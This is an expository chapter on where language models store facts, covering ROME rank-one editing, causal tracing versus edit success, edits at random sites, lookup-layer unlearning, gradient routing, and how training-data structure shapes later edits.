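Someone who wants a model to stop naming Dublin as Ireland's capital might start by finding where the model stores that fact. Conversely, when changing a small part of a model changes one fact and little else, researchers have taken this as evidence that the part held the fact. Meng and colleagues drew that conclusion from rank-one editing, the method used for several edits in the previous section.

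### Rank-one editing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduces an editing method called ROME, which builds on the idea that an MLP layer's matrix W acts as a key-value memory. For example, to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME changes W in one middle layer so that the Space Needle's key returns a new value.

To find the key k\*, the researchers run the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name, and average the neuron activations at the last token.

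They find the value v\* by optimisation, without yet changing any weights. They replace the layer's output at the subject's last token with an adjustable vector, and adjust it until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

The last step is to calculate a new matrix that returns v\* for k\* exactly and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible, measured by squared error. The solution is

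new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly neurons tend to be active, alone and together. The addition is a single outer product, which is a matrix of rank one. If the layer receives some other key q, its output moves by a fraction of the full correction v\* − Wk\*:

fraction = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹q) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Suppose k\* is (1, 1), and the two neurons have average squared activations of 4 and 1 and no tendency to be active together. A subject with the key (1, 0) then receives 20 per cent of the correction, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 80 per cent. Without C, each would receive half. The update relies mostly on the neuron that is less active on ordinary text.

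Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts to insert. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that share the true answer, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Testing similar subjects would miss damage to other facts about the edited subject, which Takahashi and colleagues later found to be severe. When Meng and colleagues edited knowledge neurons instead, the new answer was more probable than the true one in only 28.7 per cent of cases, barely more than the 22.2 per cent before editing.

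The researchers also repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best to paraphrases when made at the subject's last token, and the effect peaked at layer 18, one of the middle layers that causal tracing had identified. They took this to confirm that the model stores facts in the MLPs of those layers. But both results are averages over many facts, so their agreement does not show that each fact is easiest to edit where tracing locates it. And if any middle layer can store any fact, as the researchers had conjectured, a successful edit at layer 18 does not show that the old fact was stored there.

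### Tracing scores and edit success

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing with editing one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly, and traced each fact by restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers. The standard editing methods change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but for many facts tracing peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

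They then edited every fact separately at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and at eight other layers between 1 and 28. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises "Cork" from 1 to 80 per cent scores 0.79/0.99, or 0.80.

If facts were easiest to change where tracing locates them, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for facts with a high tracing score there. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

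| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing score | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds only 0.1 percentage points to the explained variance in edit success. This exaggerates the contrast between layer and tracing as predictors, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. Much of the variance that the layer explains probably comes from failed edits at layer 28, and scores for the remaining edits vary too little for anything to predict them well.

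Other experiments in the same study avoid this problem. Hase and colleagues changed the editing task in four ways to make it more like tracing, and tried ROME, its multi-layer version MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

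Tracing scores were most clearly related to editing success in a task called Fact Forcing. As in causal tracing, the experimenter adds noise to the subject, but then edits the weights until the model gives the true answer despite the noise. When the edits were made by fine-tuning, tracing scores explained about 3 percentage points of additional variation in editing success, compared with 1.5 in the other tasks. The noise seems to account for this difference, since changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, made little difference. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing scores to choose the layer.

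Another task was to erase a fact by lowering the true answer's probability. Tracing hardly helped here either, although we might expect a fact's location to matter more for erasing it than for adding one. A high score on this task does not show that the weights have lost the fact, because an edit can also lower the probability by blocking the answer anywhere between the stored fact and the output.

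Traces of single facts may also be too unstable to predict edit success well. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and found the peak at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the phrasing. Traces that vary this much would correlate only weakly with edit success, even if a fact's true location mattered.

A more direct test is to edit every fact at every layer and see which layer works best. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, did this with an improved version of ROME in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best for a whole dataset. In most cases the two were within about two percentage points. The gap was widest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text:

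| Layer edited | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best single layer for all facts | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

The first row is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of dozens of results for each fact partly selects for luck. The best place to edit therefore seems to depend much more on the model than on the fact, which helps explain why a fixed choice of layer works well in practice. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026), mainstream methods still edit early MLP layers and take the key from the subject's last token.

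### Why edits work away from the located layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For example, an edit at layer 6 that promotes "Cork" strongly enough will change the answer from "Dublin" to "Cork", even though everything that supported "Dublin" is still in place.

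They found this puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and there is evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it. Meng and colleagues had cited a different study, in which reordering the layers did little harm. But overriding does not require layers to be interchangeable, because ROME optimises v\* by running all the later layers, so it can find a different vector for each site, suited to the processing that follows.

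Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their attribute-computation paths. If several layers must transform the subject's representation before the model can answer, editing any of them can change the answer, wherever the fact is stored. This could explain successful edits in early layers. It fits less well with ROME's success at layer 25 of GPT-J, since the paths in Llama and Qwen ended on average in the first quarter of the network. Overriding explains such late edits better, although GPT-J's paths might be longer.

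Which explanation is right may not matter for correcting an answer, but it does for deleting private or dangerous information. An override leaves the original fact in the weights, where a different prompt or further training might recover it.

### Edits at random sites

A successful edit is weak evidence about a site unless edits at other sites fail, and the comparison is fair only if each site gets the best possible edit. Wang and Veitch (2025) show how much this matters in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B using 817 questions that people often answer with misconceptions. An earlier method used classifiers to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best separated true answers from false. Adding a fixed vector to the output of each of these heads made the model more truthful.

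Wang and Veitch first repeated this with 16 sets of 16 random heads. The random heads did much worse, which seemed to confirm that the located heads were special. They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimised to make true answers more likely than false ones. The located heads now did about as well as training all the heads together, but in many cases the random heads did too. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each as effective as training all the heads together, and the classifiers had not been especially accurate on any of the five.

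The located heads' original advantage apparently came from the crude edit, which used the same activation statistics as the search that found them. In the optimised version, each edit writes only through the chosen heads, but its strength can depend on the outputs of every head in the layer, so even single-head edits are not entirely local. Truthfulness is also a general tendency, which may be adjustable from more places in a model than a single fact is.

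### Reversed questions and synonyms

A rank-one edit might change only how the model completes certain strings of words. Niu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. The edits produced the new answer to the original prompt in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, but scores were much lower when the researchers reversed the question or used a synonym.

One edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Rome" with "is the capital of Italy" and "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada". Another edit changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. The edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

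The answer about Rome is weak evidence by itself, since a city could be the capital of both countries. The answer about Ottawa contradicts the edit more directly. Even so, we should expect ROME to fail on reversed prompts, because it changes the output for Canada's key and a prompt that starts with "Ottawa" produces a different key. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction, and said that GPT stores the two directions of a fact separately. If they are right, the failure shows that the edit changed only one of the two, and both could still be stored locally.

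The synonym test is harder for a localist to explain. Someone who knows what "toothache" means cannot give different advice for tooth pain without contradicting themselves, and a model that stores the fact in one place should not give different advice either. The edit evidently attached the new answer to a particular wording. Niu and colleagues count this as further evidence that MLP weights hold only patterns of word use. But a model could hold a more general version of the fact that ROME failed to reach, so the test is stronger evidence against the edit than against such a store.

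Researchers also used ROME on grammar, changing the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". The change did not carry over to sentences about pilots. When editing a fact, leaving other subjects unchanged would count as success, but here it shows that ROME changed the model's behaviour on one phrase without changing the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs.

### Editing the layers that look facts up

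Causal tracing fails as a guide to editing, but other methods of locating a fact may still work. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that look for parts with a large effect on the output from methods that look for the stage at which the model retrieves the fact. They expected the first kind to pick out mainly the late parts that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Editing those parts could stop the model from using the fact to answer one type of question but leave it available for another.

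They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and began with the athletes and sports from "Fact Finding". To find the lookup stage, they trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact facts have too many possible answers for this method, so they first identified the parts of the model that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that contribute most through those parts.

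The edits were ordinary fine-tuning, restricted to the chosen parts of the model. They taught it a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while preserving its other facts and its predictions of general text. Most of the comparison methods, including causal tracing and random selection, could change the same number of weights.

All the training used the same sentence format, so Guo and colleagues tested the edited models with multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well, producing the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than the other methods. On CounterFact, lookup edits also carried over best to multiple-choice questions and disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less.

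The researchers then tried to recover the original facts. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half, where guessing among the three sports would be right a third of the time. The retraining recovered as much as 63 per cent of the lost answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after lookup edits. Similarly, classifiers could still identify the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by tracing, whereas after lookup edits they detected the new sport in earlier layers and more consistently.

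These results agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, which often did no better than updating the whole model. They also show that knowing something about where a model retrieves facts can help to change them more thoroughly. However, most methods did about equally well when the task was to change every athlete in one sport. The relearning test was informative only for the smaller sports edits, because none of the methods allowed much recovery on CounterFact.

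The success of lookup edits also does not prove that the edited MLPs stored the facts. An early edit changes the input to all later layers, so it should affect more types of question than a late edit, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Guo and colleagues included random MLPs as a control, but the best control would be MLPs at the same depth as the edited ones that play no part in the lookup. Their results at most localise facts to groups of layers with many thousands of neurons, and each fact may still be distributed across those neurons.

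### Making knowledge local during training

Developers can also decide where a model will store something before it learns it. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and co-authors introduced in 2024, controls which parts of a network can learn from which texts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for an unwanted topic, and treat the training texts in three ways:

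| Training text | What the method does | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | Sets the gradients of all other weights to zero | Reserved weights |
| Labelled as other topics | Sets the reserved weights to zero while the model reads the text | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Nothing | All weights |

Training on the text labelled as other topics teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developers permanently set those weights to zero to remove the topic.

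Like Wybitul and colleagues in their study of collateral damage, Shilov and colleagues trained a small Wikipedia model with a few weights reserved for biology. They deleted those weights, retrained the model on a mixture that included biology, and measured how many steps it took to match a normal model at biology. It took 350 steps, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone RMU, a standard unlearning method, took 50.

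Because labels are never perfect, the researchers also tested the effect of leaving unwanted text unlabelled. They trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. When 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled, deleting the part of the model reserved for Spanish left as much knowledge of Spanish as a normal model would gain from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Unlabelled Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved part, relative to the size of the weights, than English text did. Once that part has begun to specialise, further learning about the same topic apparently tends to happen there.

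This shows that a transformer can keep a body of knowledge in a small, removable part, though the biology model needed 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same performance on other topics. It does not show that ordinary training produces such parts. The separation is also between topics, not individual facts, so thousands of biology facts may still be distributed over the same neurons within the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models are far smaller than leading ones, and that they measured loss on biology text, not the ability to use biological knowledge.

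A different architecture can localise single facts. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies a model that retrieves facts by selecting from many small units in a separate memory. For each fact, one unit receives 93 to 98 per cent of the selection weight, and intervening on a different unit leaves recall intact. The model uses the same unit when the fact is the second step of a two-step question, so editing that unit can also change the answers to such questions. The paper does not rule out that other weights carry related information.

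### How training data affect later edits

Even in an ordinary transformer, how facts in the training data relate to each other affects what an edit can do. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained six-layer models with 31 million parameters on facts they had invented, so they knew exactly which facts depended on each other. In the simplest dataset, each of 120,000 subjects had six unrelated attributes.

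The researchers could change one of these facts by fine-tuning the MLP or the attention in any single layer, with little damage to other facts. ROME worked best in the first layer. Activation patching also pointed to the first layer, at the subject, so it correctly predicted where ROME would work best. It did not predict the best layers for fine-tuning, which preserved other facts best in the last layers when the task was to change ten facts. The best place to edit therefore depended on the editing method, even though the stored facts were the same.

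In a second dataset, two attributes always had matching values, so either one determined the other. ROME changed the chosen attribute every time, but changed the matching one in only 90 per cent of cases. To make the model forget the first attribute, the researchers also trained it to give the same value of that attribute for every subject. Fine-tuning all the weights without restriction left the second attribute almost intact, so anyone could have used it to work out the values the model had supposedly forgotten. Restricting the updates to low-rank matrices removed more of the second attribute.

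A third dataset had chains of facts, such as that Mary works at Acme, that Acme is in Springfield and that Mary therefore lives in Springfield. Changing Mary's employer in the model almost never changed the town she lived in. The model could also store facts about only about 80,000 subjects, a third fewer than with unrelated facts, even though it could have worked out where everyone lived from their employers and a short list of company towns. Iofinova and Alistarh infer that the model had not fully learned the rule, and showing it each example five times as often did not fix this. It had probably memorised many people's towns separately. If so, an editor would have to change Mary's town as well as her employer, however precisely the first edit was targeted.
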